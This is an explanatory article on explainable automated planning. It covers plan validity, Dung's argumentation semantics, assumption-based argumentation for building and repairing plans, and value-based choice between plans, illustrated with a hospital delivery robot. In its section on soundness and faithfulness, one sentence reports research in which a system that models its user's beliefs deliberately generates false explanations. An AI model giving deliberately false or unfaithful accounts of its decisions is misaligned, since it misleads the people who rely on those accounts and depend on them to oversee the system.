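# How an AI system can justify its plans to people: planning by argument and self-generated explanation

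## Plans, arguments and explanations: what the reader needs first

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that computes plans, which are series of actions leading from a present situation to a goal. Engineers use planners, the programs that compute these plans, to route warehouse robots, send underwater vehicles on inspection missions and control voltage in electricity networks. People who work alongside such a system, or are responsible for what it does, often want to know why it chose one plan when they would have chosen another. Explainable planning is the study of how the system can answer them. In one family of methods, based on argumentation, the system builds reasons for and against a plan, works out which of them hold up, and offers those as its justification.

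Interest in explanation goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which advised physicians on antimicrobial treatment. Writing about MYCIN in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. Explainable planning took shape as a field from 2017. The US defence research agency DARPA had just launched a programme on explaining machine learning, and Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) argued in *Explainable Planning* that planners were well placed to meet the same demand because they work from explicit models.

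### What a planner takes in and what it returns

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes. Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, write the state that results from carrying out action *a* in state *S* as

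γ(*S*, *a*) = (*S* \ post(*a*)⁻) ∪ post(*a*)⁺

where post(*a*)⁻ holds the deleted facts and post(*a*)⁺ the added ones. If the preconditions of *a* do not hold in *S*, the result is undefined. A plan is valid when the preconditions of every action hold in the state that the earlier actions have produced, and the goal holds at the end.

Classical planning, as Sarwar (2025) describes it in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, assumes that the planner can observe the world completely, that the world does not change while the planner works, and that every action's outcome is certain. Temporal planning adds durations and deadlines, which the following example needs.

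A hospital robot leaves the pharmacy at minute 0 with medicine for a ward and must arrive by minute 16. It has three actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the lift | Robot at pharmacy | Robot at lift, no longer at pharmacy | 6 |
| Ride to the ward | Robot at lift, lift open | Robot at ward, no longer at lift | 2 |
| Take the ramp | Robot at pharmacy | Robot at ward, no longer at pharmacy | 14 |

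With the lift running, the robot would reach the ward at minute 8. But the lift is closed from minute 5 to minute 15. A robot that drove there would arrive at minute 6, wait nine minutes for the precondition "lift open" to become true, and reach the ward at minute 17, one minute late. By the ramp it arrives at minute 14. Only the ramp plan is valid, and the planner returns it. In the notation of the plans that Fox and colleagues print, the whole output would be a single line with a start time, an action with the things it involves, and a duration:

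```
0.000: (take_ramp robot pharmacy ward) [14.000]
```

A nurse who knows that the lift is normally the quick way up asks why the robot took the ramp. The planner's line of output doesn't mention the lift, the closure or the deadline because its format has no place for them. All three were in the problem that the planner received.

Longer plans leave out more of the reasons for their steps. Fox and colleagues give a twelve-step plan for two planetary rovers in which one, Rover0, takes a rock sample and does little else. Rover0 cannot reach the site of the soil sample and does not carry the camera needed for the photograph, so the rock sample is the only job it can do. A reader of the plan would have to work that out from the problem description. In another of their examples, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare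 for the evening peak, when the load will be too heavy for anyone to rearrange the flows. That plan does not state the reason for the step either.

Fox and colleagues warn against stating the obvious, such as answering "why did you do that?" with "because it got me closer to the goal". In their view, a person who asks for an explanation wants a piece of knowledge that she believes the system has and she lacks. The one fact the nurse lacks is that the lift is closed, so an answer should include it.

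### Arguments, attacks and what survives them

An argument is a conclusion together with the rules and assumptions from which it follows. Three arguments bear on the nurse's question.

- **Ramp:** the robot should take the ramp, since the ramp gets it to the ward at minute 14, before the deadline, on the assumption that no other route is quicker.
- **Lift:** the lift route is quicker, since six minutes and two minutes make eight, on the assumption that the lift is running when the robot gets there.
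- **Closure:** the lift is not running when the robot gets there, since the robot arrives at minute 6 and the notice gives a closure from minute 5 to minute 15.

One argument attacks another when it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of the other's assumptions. Lift attacks Ramp because it contradicts Ramp's assumption that no other route is quicker. Closure attacks Lift because it contradicts Lift's assumption that the lift is running, and no argument attacks Closure.

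The standard theory of how to settle such disputes comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung ignores what the arguments are made of. His argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation recording which attacks which. (Assumption-based argumentation, a related formal system, fills in the inside of each argument with rules and assumptions.) For the hospital the framework is simply

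Closure → Lift → Ramp

with each arrow standing for an attack. A set of arguments *defends* an argument when the set attacks everything that attacks it. A set is *admissible* when its members do not attack one another or themselves and the set defends every one of them. Three arguments make eight possible sets, and only three of these are admissible: the empty set, the set containing Closure alone, and the set containing Closure and Ramp. Ramp by itself fails, since it has no reply to Lift. Lift fails with or without company, since its only possible defender would have to attack Closure and none does.

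An extension is an admissible set that also satisfies some stated rule about how much to accept. The most cautious rule gives the *grounded* extension, and a short calculation finds it. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. Starting from nothing,

*F*(∅) = {Closure}
*F*({Closure}) = {Closure, Ramp}
*F*({Closure, Ramp}) = {Closure, Ramp}

The first step accepts every argument that has no attackers, which here is only Closure. The second step accepts Ramp, because Closure attacks Lift, Ramp's only attacker. Further steps add nothing, so Closure and Ramp form the grounded extension. The system accepts these two arguments and rejects Lift.

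Dung also defines bolder rules. A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. For the hospital, it contains the same two arguments, but the rules can differ when arguments attack each other. In his example, the former US president Richard Nixon was a Republican, and so presumably not a pacifist, but also a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist. These two arguments attack each other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each view of Nixon, while the grounded extension is empty. The robot would face the same conflict if it had two routes of equal length and an argument for each that denied the other. Mahesar and Parsons use the grounded rule to explain plans, so the argument for a plan is accepted only if the planning model supports none of the objections to it.

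An accepted argument can later be rejected. Suppose a porter reports that the engineers finished early and the lift was running again by minute 6. This fourth argument attacks Closure, so Closure is no longer accepted. Lift is then accepted again, and Ramp no longer is. *On the acceptability of arguments … 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's article, calls an argument that recovers in this way "reinstated". It also distinguishes accepting from believing, since a person may have to accept a supreme court's ruling without believing it to be right. The calculation uses only the arguments and attacks that somebody has put in, so if nobody mentions the porter's report, the system will go on accepting Closure.

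The ramp plan remains valid after the porter's report, since minute 14 still meets the deadline, but the claim that no route is quicker no longer holds. So it matters which property of the plan an explanation is meant to establish. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, build this into their definition. A planner produces a plan with some desired property, for instance that it works or that it is optimal. An explanation is whatever lets the person verify that the alternative she has in mind either lacks the property or has it but is no better than the chosen plan.

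### Sound, faithful, understood

Suppose the nurse now reads on the robot's screen: "The lift is closed until minute 15. The robot would have arrived at minute 17 by the lift, but it will arrive at minute 14 by the ramp." This is a good answer, but people might want three different things from it, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

The answer is *sound* if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The nurse can check this with the closure notice and a watch. It is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the decision, which she can't check with either. If the planner tried routes in a fixed order, starting with the ramp, and stopped at the first one that met the deadline, then the closure played no part in the choice, and the answer is sound but unfaithful.

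Some designers have built systems of this kind on purpose. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, observed that existing explanation facilities produced little more than a trace of the detailed problem-solving steps, which suited a system's maintenance engineers far better than its users. They proposed that an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add further information. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied the idea to plans for machining parts on a lathe. Their tool reconstructs lines of reasoning that could justify the feature of the plan the user has questioned, without using the trace at all. The result is a justification, a set of reasons why the plan is a good one. Those reasons may be entirely sound, but the planner may not have used them. The same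 doubt applies to the accounts that language models give of their own decisions.

A true but unfaithful justification can mislead people about what the planner will do on other days, though it is probably harmless for a person who only wants to know whether today's plan is acceptable. A nurse who believes the robot took the ramp because of the closure will expect it at minute 8 whenever the lift is running. But the planner with the fixed list will send it up the ramp again, and it will arrive at minute 14.

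It is just as easy to produce an explanation that is faithful but not sound. For example, the planner might really compare the two routes but use last week's closure notice, even though the lift is running today. The explanation "The ramp, because the lift is closed" then reports exactly what led to the decision, but its premise is false. This failure is useful because a technician can learn from the explanation what to repair.

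Understanding depends on the person as well as on the text. The nurse understands the explanation if she can use it, for example to work out that if the lift had reopened at minute 10, the robot could have reached the ward at minute 12, and the lift would have been the better route. An explanation can be sound and still be no use to the person reading it. Chakraborti and colleagues describe certificates which prove that a planning problem has no solution, and which may take the form of a large decision diagram. They note that these certificates are useful to designers and other programs but are not meant for end users. A person can also understand a false explanation and be satisfied with it. If the screen had wrongly blamed a power cut, the nurse would have understood that too. The survey discusses methods that learn which explanations users find satisfactory, and points out that the results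 "may no longer be true". It also cites work showing that a system which models its user's beliefs can deliberately generate false explanations once its designers drop the requirement that explanations agree with the facts.

### Explaining the search, the model or the plan

An answer to "Why did the robot take the ramp?" could explain different things. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish between explaining the algorithm that searched for the plan, the model of the world that the algorithm used, and the resulting plan.

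An explanation of the search describes which partial plans the planner tried, in what order, and which it abandoned. One tool in the survey displays the search tree and lets the user explore it. This helps the person who writes or debugs the algorithm, but it would help the nurse very little. Many planners choose their next step using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal obtained by solving a simplified version of the problem. Fox and colleagues judge even the vocabulary of such methods unfit for explaining a decision to a person.

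An explanation of the model points to the facts and actions in the problem description that make the plan a good one, such as "The lift is closed from minute 5 to minute 15". It holds whichever algorithm found the plan, because anyone who has the model can check the plan against it. Most research on explainable planning explains the model. This is easier because model-builders try to follow the maxim "axioms, not advice", which Fox and colleagues attribute to the planning researcher Drew McDermott. It means that a model should describe what an agent can do in the world and leave out hints on how to search. A person who knows hospitals but has never seen a planner can therefore read the model and dispute it. She may also have a different model in mind, in which the lift runs all day. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of explanation in systems that reason, includes reconciling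 such differences as part of explaining a planner, along with explaining the algorithm and the model.

An explanation of the plan describes its actions and how they are connected. A single trip up a ramp needs little description, but for a plan of several hundred steps the system may have to summarise, group actions under intermediate goals, or show only the links by which an early action makes a later one possible, such as the link between the transformer in the afternoon and the supply in the evening.

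Systems that learn to act by trial and error need a somewhat different division. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they try to explain: the agent's whole policy (the rule that assigns an action to every state), one sequence of events, or one action in one situation.

What we choose to explain limits what the explanation can be faithful to. An explanation drawn from the model alone can establish that the ramp was the only way to meet the deadline, but it would be equally correct for a planner that compared both routes and for one that had the ramp at the top of its list. Telling those planners apart requires looking at the search. This is possible, at least in principle, with a conventional planner. Fox and colleagues note that most planners make each choice by a specific, repeatable mechanism that their programmers understand.

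## Building a plan by arguing for and against it

In the hospital example, the planner returned the ramp route first, and the arguments about it came afterwards. A system can also build the plan out of arguments, so that the finished plan includes the objections to it and the replies to them. Researchers have worked on this using assumption-based argumentation (ABA), the formal system that builds each argument from rules and assumptions.

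### Rules, assumptions and contraries

Čyras, Fan and colleagues, in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, define arguments and attacks in terms of simpler things. An ABA framework, in the standard form set out by De Angelis, Fioravanti and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks (Extended Version with Proofs)*, has four parts:

- a *language*, which is the set of sentences that the system can use;
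- a set of *rules* of the form *s*₀ ← *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, meaning that *s*₀ holds if all of *s*₁ to *s*ₘ hold (a rule with nothing after the arrow is a fact);
- a set of *assumptions*, which are sentences that the system may take for granted until an argument contradicts them;
- a *contrary* for each assumption, which is the sentence that contradicts it.

The arguments about the ramp, the lift and the closure need three rules:

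```
take_ramp     ←  ramp_in_time, no_quicker_route
lift_quicker  ←  lift_trip_8_minutes, lift_running
lift_stopped  ←  notice_5_to_15, robot_there_at_6, notice_correct
```

Three of the sentences on the right are assumptions, and the table gives the contrary of each. The other four are facts.

| Assumption | Contrary |
|---|---|
| no_quicker_route | lift_quicker |
| lift_running | lift_stopped |
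| notice_correct | reopened_early |

An argument is a tree. Its conclusion stands at the top, below each sentence stand the sentences from which one rule derives it, and every branch ends in a fact or an assumption. The usual notation puts the assumptions on the left and the conclusion on the right:

{no_quicker_route} ⊢ take_ramp
{lift_running} ⊢ lift_quicker
{notice_correct} ⊢ lift_stopped

An assumption also counts as a one-line argument for itself. One argument attacks another when its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other relies on. So the argument for lift_stopped attacks the argument for lift_quicker, which attacks the argument for take_ramp, and Dung's calculation accepts the ramp as before.

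ABA allows attacks only on assumptions, so whoever writes the framework decides in advance which premises can be challenged. A nurse who thinks the robot could reach the lift in four minutes, before it closes, cannot object, because this framework treats the arrival at minute 6 as a fact. The porter's report that the lift reopened early can defeat the closure argument only because notice_correct is listed as an assumption.

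### Chaining backward from the goal

Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024), in *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*, use ABA to plan for an agent that keeps learning about its environment. The rules are causal models the agent has learned. Each links a cause, made up of a state of the environment and an event such as an action, to the state that follows. The assumptions are the events and actions the agent supposes will happen. Because the agent learned its models from experience, any of them may be wrong, so it must be able to drop them.

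A goal is a state that the agent should reach at a given future time. To find a plan, the agent starts at the goal and works backward, considering only actions that lead there. If it worked forward instead, it would have to imagine everything it might do now and follow the consequences, and the number of possible actions in the real world is practically unlimited.

1. Find a causal model whose effect is the goal, take its cause as a new subgoal, and repeat. The resulting chain is the argument for performing the task, which Eberding and colleagues call the *proponent*.
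2. For every model in the chain, look for other models which imply that it will fail under some condition. Each of these gives an *opponent*, an argument that attacks the chain.
3. Turn the condition on which an opponent depends into an "anti-goal", a state that must not come about, and chain backward from it to find something that would prevent it.
4. Add whatever prevents it to the proponent as a counterattack. A new action brings its own assumptions, so check these for attacks as well.
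5. Stop when the proponent has an answer to every attack.

The proponent and opponent draw on the same models and observations, even though they are named like the two parties in a debate. The proponent must answer every opponent, whereas an opponent succeeds by defeating any one assumption in the chain.

An attack counts only if it contradicts an assumption the chain needs, the contradiction overlaps with the time when the chain needs that assumption, and no other argument defeats the attack. For example, a lift closure that starts at minute 5 doesn't count against a plan that finishes using the lift by minute 4.

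The arguments that remain at the end form an extension, and Eberding and colleagues define an *explanation* as this extension. They call it "complete", but their condition, that the set counters every attack on the plan, is Dung's condition for admissible sets. (Dung's complete extensions must also contain every argument they defend.) The agent can therefore say why it chose a solution and why the arguments against it fail. It also has a list of the conditions it must bring about, and when, to keep those arguments from succeeding.

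The backward search ignores the present situation at first, so the agent considers that a path might be blocked before it checks whether anything is blocking it. If an objection cannot arise in the current environment, later steps of the search find the information that contradicts it, and the agent dismisses the objection. The objection and its answer remain in the explanation, so if the situation changes and the objection becomes valid, the agent already knows which part of the plan it affects.

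### The water hole and the snake

Eberding and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an agent whose goal is to stay in a stable condition. This is a maintenance goal, meaning the agent must keep something true rather than achieve it once. Thirst attacks the goal because it would make the agent unstable. The agent's counterattack is to walk along a path to a water hole and drink. No known objection to this plan succeeds, so the agent commits to the plan's first action and starts walking.

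Then the agent notices a dark shape on the path. It saw a snake nearby earlier, and the shape could be that snake. A snake on the path would stop the agent from reaching the water, so the observation creates a new attack on the action it has just committed to. The agent looks for a counterattack and decides to throw a stone. If the shape does not move, the agent will conclude it is not a snake and walk on.

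A person could question the agent at any point. If asked why it is looking at the dark shape, the agent would answer that the shape may be the snake it saw earlier, which would keep it from the water hole and leave it thirsty and unstable. If asked why it threw the stone, it would answer that it was testing whether the shape stays still, because then the shape is not a snake and the walk can continue. The first answer starts at the observation and follows the attack through the plan to the maintenance goal, while the second starts at the action and names the attack it is meant to remove. Eberding and colleagues do not describe how the agent would turn its graph of arguments into English.

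### A bed on the ramp

The same method can repair the hospital robot's plan. The trip by the ramp takes fourteen minutes, seven to reach the foot of the ramp and seven more to reach the ward. At minute 3, a camera shows a bed blocking the ramp. A porter can clear the ramp two minutes after being called.

The part of the plan that matters now has these rules:

```
at_ward_14      ←  at_ramp_7, ramp_clear_7
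ramp_blocked_7  ←  bed_seen_3, bed_still_there_7
bed_gone_7      ←  call_porter_5
```

The assumption ramp_clear_7 has the contrary ramp_blocked_7, and bed_still_there_7 has the contrary bed_gone_7. The call is an assumption too, since it is an action that the robot can choose, and its contrary might be that no porter is on duty. Before minute 3 nothing attacked ramp_clear_7. The sight of the bed now produces an attack on it, and the robot needs an argument that defeats the attack. A call at minute 5 provides one:

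Call → Bed → Ramp trip

The robot adds the call to its plan and leaves the rest unchanged. It has no reason to reconsider its drive to the foot of the ramp, because the bed does not affect that step. It also does not have to go through the arguments about the lift again, because that route still cannot get it to the ward before minute 17.

The robot does not have to call at once. If it calls at minute *T*, the ramp is clear at minute *T* + 2. The robot can start up the ramp when it has arrived and the ramp is clear, and it needs seven more minutes from there:

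arrival = max(7, *T* + 2) + 7

| Call at minute | Ramp clear | Robot starts up the ramp | Robot at the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 17 |

A call by minute 5 causes no delay, because the bed is gone when the robot gets there. The call must come by minute 7 to meet the deadline of minute 16.

Eberding and colleagues say that such repairs could "in theory" let an agent work out a large plan while it has plenty of computing time, then mend only the affected parts when something unexpected happens and time is short. The hospital example suggests when this holds. The repair stays local if the robot calls the porter by minute 5, but a call at minute 6 or 7 makes the robot arrive later than planned, so the system must recheck everything that depends on the arrival time. Here only the deadline does, but in a larger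 plan many things could. The repair can also cause trouble elsewhere. If another part of the plan needed the same porter at minute 6, calling him to the ramp would attack that part, and the system would have to search for an answer to that attack too.

Eberding and colleagues expect that the same mechanism could handle "what if" questions. Someone would add a hypothetical attack, such as a bed that isn't there, and the system would look for counterattacks as it does after a real observation.

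### Explanation without a listener

In the nurse example, an explanation was the answer to a question the nurse asked the robot. Eberding and colleagues define the word differently. For them, an explanation depends on the agent's experience, the goal, and the attacks and counterattacks the agent can compute, but not on who hears it or whether anyone does.

This definition comes from an earlier claim about learning. Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, argued that a system can learn many kinds of task without a teacher only if it generates explanations for its own use. Such a learner, he reasoned, faces a world too large to observe completely and meets things that its designers did not foresee. It has to guess how a new thing works, and because it can't know beforehand which of the things it has learned will help, it must work this out on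 the spot from what it observes and what it is trying to do. This is abduction, reasoning from an observation to whatever would account for it, which Thórisson regards as a process of explanation.

Many of the guesses will be wrong, and some will contradict one another. The learner makes progress only if these conflicts become fewer, so it needs arguments for and against competing guesses to decide which to keep. Thórisson calls a coherent set of such arguments an explanation. The learner therefore uses explanation both to form its guesses and to choose between them. If he is right, a general learner must be able to reason, represent causes and effects, inspect its own knowledge, and build large models from small ones.

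Thórisson considers seven objections, four of which are to his definitions of argument or explanation, knowledge, learning, and reasoning. He replies most fully to the one about argument. He judges arguments by their usefulness, not by their truth as people usually do, because a learner in the physical world can never be sure that it has the truth. For example, the claim that flamingos are pink because of the carotene in their food is a good argument if changing the food changes their colour.

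The remaining three objections concern the hypothesis itself. The first is that a machine might learn in this general way without any reasoning. Thórisson replies that information about the world arrives piece by piece, so the learner must store it in parts that it can compare and revise separately, and that anything which does this is reasoning, however its designers built it. The second is that the hypothesis presupposes a "language of thought", for which there is little empirical evidence. He accepts this only in the loose sense that some system of rules must govern how a mind handles its models. The third is that artificial neural networks and animals seem to learn without explaining anything. He replies that the networks of 2021 stopped learning after a single training session, so they were not learning cumulatively, and that a future network that did so would need the abilities he describes.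 He also argues that a rabbit finding its way through a forest relies on internal explanations, even though it cannot examine them or pass them on.

The replies about reasoning and about rabbits make the hypothesis hard to refute. If every process that weighs one guess against another counts as explanation, then any apparent counterexample can be reinterpreted as a system that explains things to itself in a hidden way. The rabbit also shows that a system could satisfy the hypothesis completely and still be unable to answer a nurse's questions. The agent on the path to the water hole can answer questions because its designers store its arguments explicitly, which the hypothesis does not strictly require.

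Thórisson contrasts his view with the more common one that explanation is a social act, in which one party passes information to another. He does not cover how a system explains its thoughts and actions to others. Eberding and colleagues likewise distinguish their explanations from those in most research on explainable AI, which describe to a developer how a system processed its data. Their explanations describe the environment, and the agent needs them before anybody asks because it uses them to decide what to do. The same structure therefore selects the plan and justifies it, though this does not settle whether the system is transparent.

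Leaving out the listener also has a disadvantage, because the definition provides no way to pick out the facts a particular person wants. The extension behind the robot's repaired plan contains the ramp, the lift, the closure, the bed, the porter and every hypothetical obstacle the system considered and dismissed, but a nurse who has seen the bed may only want to know that a porter is coming.

### When a set of arguments is a plan

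A set of arguments can survive every attack and still fail to describe a workable series of actions if the rules are set up badly. Fan (2018), in *On Generating Explainable Plans with Assumption-Based Argumentation*, gives a way to translate a classical planning problem into an ABA framework that is meant to prevent this. The plan must have a fixed number of steps, with one action at each step.

Every possible action at every step becomes an assumption. Here an assumption may have several contraries. For an action, these are all the other actions at the same step and, for each of its preconditions, the sentence that the precondition is not met. That sentence is also an assumption, so an opponent can assert it without giving a reason, and the proponent must then show that the precondition holds. A fact that holds at one step carries over to the next on the assumption that nothing has changed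 it. One rule derives the overall goal from all the conditions that make it up.

Fan states two theorems about this translation. First, every plan that solves the problem corresponds to an admissible set of arguments in which every member helps to defend the goal. Second, the actions assumed in any such set, taken in order of their steps, form a solution. A search for such a set will therefore find a plan whenever one of the given length exists, and any plan it finds will work.

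The example is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with two discs and three rods. A player may move one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The goal here is to have the small disc on the second rod and the large disc on the third, which takes two moves. The argument for this plan faces eleven kinds of attack. Five concern the first move. One is that a different move is made at that step, and the other four are that one of the move's preconditions fails: the disc is where the plan has it, nothing is on top of it, nothing is on the place where it is going, and it is smaller than whatever it will lie on. (The puzzle counts every disc as smaller than a rod.) The same five apply to the second move. The eleventh is that the small disc does not stay on the second rod while the large one moves. Every attack can be answered, and the answers explain the plan by showing that each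 precondition holds when it is needed and that the goal holds at the end.

The method also shows why a bad plan fails. In another example, the plan first moves the small disc to the third rod and then puts the large disc on top of it. Most of the attacks on the second move can be answered. But the move requires the large disc to be smaller than the small one, and no rule can derive that, so the attack that denies this precondition goes unanswered, and a person can see from it exactly what is wrong with the plan.

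Fan only sketches the proofs, and the theorems apply to one plan length at a time. If no acceptable set exists for five steps, there may still be a plan with six. The translation has no durations, so it can't represent the robot's deadline. The explanations show that a plan works but not that it is a good one. Fan leaves for later research the questions of why one plan is better than another and why no plan can reach a certain goal. The theorems also depend on the problem description, so a plan that corresponds to an acceptable set of arguments can still fail in practice if the description is wrong. Eberding and colleagues offer no comparable theorem for their procedure, which has to handle learned models, goals at particular times and conditions that the agent must maintain.

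### Rules with numbers in them

Fan writes rules as templates, such as "move disc *D* from *A* to *B* at step *K*". In standard ABA, a template is shorthand for a separate rule for every combination of values, and writing out all these rules is called *grounding*. With two discs, three rods and three steps, *A* and *B* can each be any of the five objects, so the move template gives 2 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 150 actions, including impossible moves. Ten discs need at least 1,023 moves, and the same template then gives 10 × 13 × 13 × 1,023 actions, or about 1.7 million. Each is an assumption that up to 1,689 other actions at the same step can attack.

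If the values are times or distances, the list may be endless. Thórisson's group ran into this problem when it began to combine ABA with AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA is a program that learns causal models and uses them to control an agent, such as a robot, in real time. In 2024 it could already reason backward from goals to actions, but it could not yet handle conflicting goals or competing ways of reaching one goal. The group intended ABA to add these abilities. It used an existing program, abagraph, which computes graphs of ABA arguments but works only with sentences that contain no variables.

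Thompson and Thórisson, in *ABA Argument Graphs with Constraints*, describe how they extended it. Their example is a robot hand. A rule without variables can express that a hand at position 25 which receives a command to move by 10 will be at position 35 a tenth of a second later. It is no help with a hand at position 26. The extended program uses variables for the hand, its position and the distance, and keeps a separate list of constraints on them:

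final position = initial position + distance moved

The system starts from the goal of having some hand at position 35. Once it finds a hand at position 25, the constraint gives a distance of 10. If another constraint limits the hand's movement to less than 50 and the calculated distance is larger, the system abandons that line of argument. The part of the program that builds the arguments still treats a variable as an ordinary name, and the list of constraints does the arithmetic. Thompson and Thórisson don't prove that the extended program still accepts only admissible sets of arguments.

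De Angelis and colleagues give a general theory of such rules, which they call constrained ABA. They introduce it with an example about income tax. Anyone with an income must pay tax unless exempt, and a person is exempt if the income is at most 16,000 and comes only from a salary. Grounding these rules would mean fixing a highest possible income and writing out a rule for every amount below it. Constrained ABA keeps income as a variable and attaches conditions to it.

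An argument with a variable in it stands for many arguments, and an attack may defeat only some of them. De Angelis and colleagues therefore distinguish a *full* attack, which defeats the argument for every value its conditions allow, from a *partial* attack, which defeats it for at least one value.

The call to the porter shows the difference. One argument concludes that the robot arrives in time if it calls at minute *T*, where *T* ≥ 3, on the assumption that *T* is early enough. Another concludes that *T* is too late if *T* > 7. This attack is partial because it succeeds for a call at minute 8 but fails for a call at minute 4. De Angelis and colleagues prove that a system can split the first argument by its conditions without changing its meaning. One part then covers calls from minute 3 to minute 7, and nothing attacks it. The other covers calls after minute 7, and the attack on it is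 full. The system can accept the first part and tell the staff to call "by minute 7". Standard ABA would need a separate argument for every possible call time.

Constrained ABA can sometimes describe the acceptable arguments finitely, even when grounding would produce infinitely many arguments. De Angelis and colleagues define admissible sets directly on the arguments with variables and identify conditions on the constraints under which this gives the same result as grounding.

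### What the group has built, and what could go wrong

Eberding and colleagues describe the combination of ABA and AERA as work in progress. They had adapted abagraph to AERA's notation so that a companion program could display the argument graphs. They report no experiment in which an agent plans by argument, and so no success rates, computing times or comparison with another planner. They said the current state of the work would appear at a conference later in 2024. The resulting paper, the two-page description of the extension to variables, includes a picture of the program partway through the robot-hand calculation but no measurements. Thórisson mentions successful tests of the group's approach to learning in human–robot interaction, but those date from 2014, ten years before the group added argumentation. Whether the group has since finished the integration is unclear. The project's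 own list of papers, OpenAERA's *Publications*, has no entry later than 2023, so it omits even the two papers from 2024.

Measurements would matter because the method could be slow. For every causal model in a plan, the agent must search its knowledge for objections, and every reply may require another search. Even in Dung's frameworks, where the arguments and attacks are given in advance, deciding whether an argument belongs to some admissible set is NP-complete. In the worst case, all known methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of arguments. Eberding and colleagues allow for this by defining an explanation in terms of the attacks that the agent is able to compute. But a plan can then pass as fully defended because the agent ran out of time before it found a fatal objection. The hospital robot, for example, has only four minutes to search between seeing the bed and reaching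 the ramp.

More computing time would not help an agent whose causal models are wrong. Eberding and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may rest on false or incomplete models. The agent on the path believes that a snake will move when a stone lands near it. If this snake lies still, the agent will conclude that the path is safe and walk towards the snake, having answered every objection it knows.

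The hospital robot could make a similar mistake. Suppose the porter needs five minutes to clear the bed, but the robot's model still has two. The robot calls at minute 5 because it calculates that this will cause no delay. The ramp is clear at minute 10 and the robot reaches the ward at minute 17, one minute late. If it had called at minute 3, it would have arrived at minute 15 despite the error. AERA tracks its confidence in each piece of its knowledge, and a system could use this to prefer the earlier call. The arguments alone give it no reason to, because both calls answer the objection equally well according to the robot's model.

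## Choosing between plans when goals, rules and values conflict

Showing that a plan works often doesn't settle which plan to choose. Several plans may reach the goal, as with the robot's two possible calls to the porter, and each may give up something another would keep.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, use an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny to show why a plan that achieves its goal can still be rejected. A man has to be in London at 4.15. The 2.30 train arrives at 4.15, so he decides to catch it. Someone could accept both premises and still reject the decision. He might be able to get there another way, the journey might stop him from doing something he wants more, or it might have side effects bad enough to make him give up going to London. Adding that the train must be the best choice "all things considered"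 doesn't help much, since nobody can consider everything and "best" still has to be defined. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat the decision as a presumption, which holds until somebody raises a challenge that the man cannot answer.

### The practical-reasoning scheme

An argument scheme is a reusable pattern of argument with a list of critical questions for challenging it. Atkinson and colleagues start from a scheme by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which an agent should take an action because it achieves a goal. They split Walton's "goal" into the state the action produces, the part of that state the agent wants, and the value that makes that part worth wanting.

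The reason a person gives for an action determines which alternatives they have to consider. Suppose a man in Liverpool takes a train to London to see a friend who is about to leave for Australia. If his reason is to be in London, the alternatives are other ways of getting there, such as driving. If his reason is to see his friend, he could go straight to Heathrow. If his reason is friendship, a telephone call and an apology might do.

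The full scheme has five parts, shown here for the robot's original trip.

| Part | The robot's argument |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | The robot is at the pharmacy with the medicine, and the lift is closed |
| Action | Take the ramp |
| New state | Robot and medicine are at the ward at minute 14, and the pharmacy has no robot |
| Goal | The medicine is at the ward by minute 16 |
| Value | The patient's health |

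Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, list seventeen critical questions and group them by the stage of reasoning at which they arise.

- **Describing the problem** (eight questions). Are the circumstances, the action, the new state and the goal possible? Does the action lead to that state, does the state include the goal, and does the goal promote the value? Is the value a legitimate one?
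- **Establishing the facts** (two questions). Are the circumstances as the agent believes? Will other people do their part? The robot's call to the porter, for example, achieves nothing if he doesn't come.
- **Choosing the action** (seven questions). Could another action produce the same state, goal or value? Does this one have side effects that harm the same value or a different one? Does it also promote some other value, or prevent an action that would?

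Fan's theorems concern the first two groups, because they establish that a plan's actions are possible and lead to the goal. The third group concerns whether the agent should carry out the plan. Atkinson and colleagues recommend settling the description and the facts first, because investigation can resolve a factual dispute, but well-informed, rational people may still want different things.

### How a ranking settles an argument

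In Dung's frameworks, an attack always succeeds. But if Sarah plans a holiday and someone objects that she can't afford it if she buys a new car, she can ignore the objection if she prefers the holiday. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, describe frameworks that allow for this. Each argument is labelled with the value it promotes, and an *audience* is an ordering of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Once the failed attacks have been deleted, Dung's calculation runs as usual. Factual arguments have the value "truth", which every audience must rank first, so an audience can't dismiss a factual objection because it prefers some other value.

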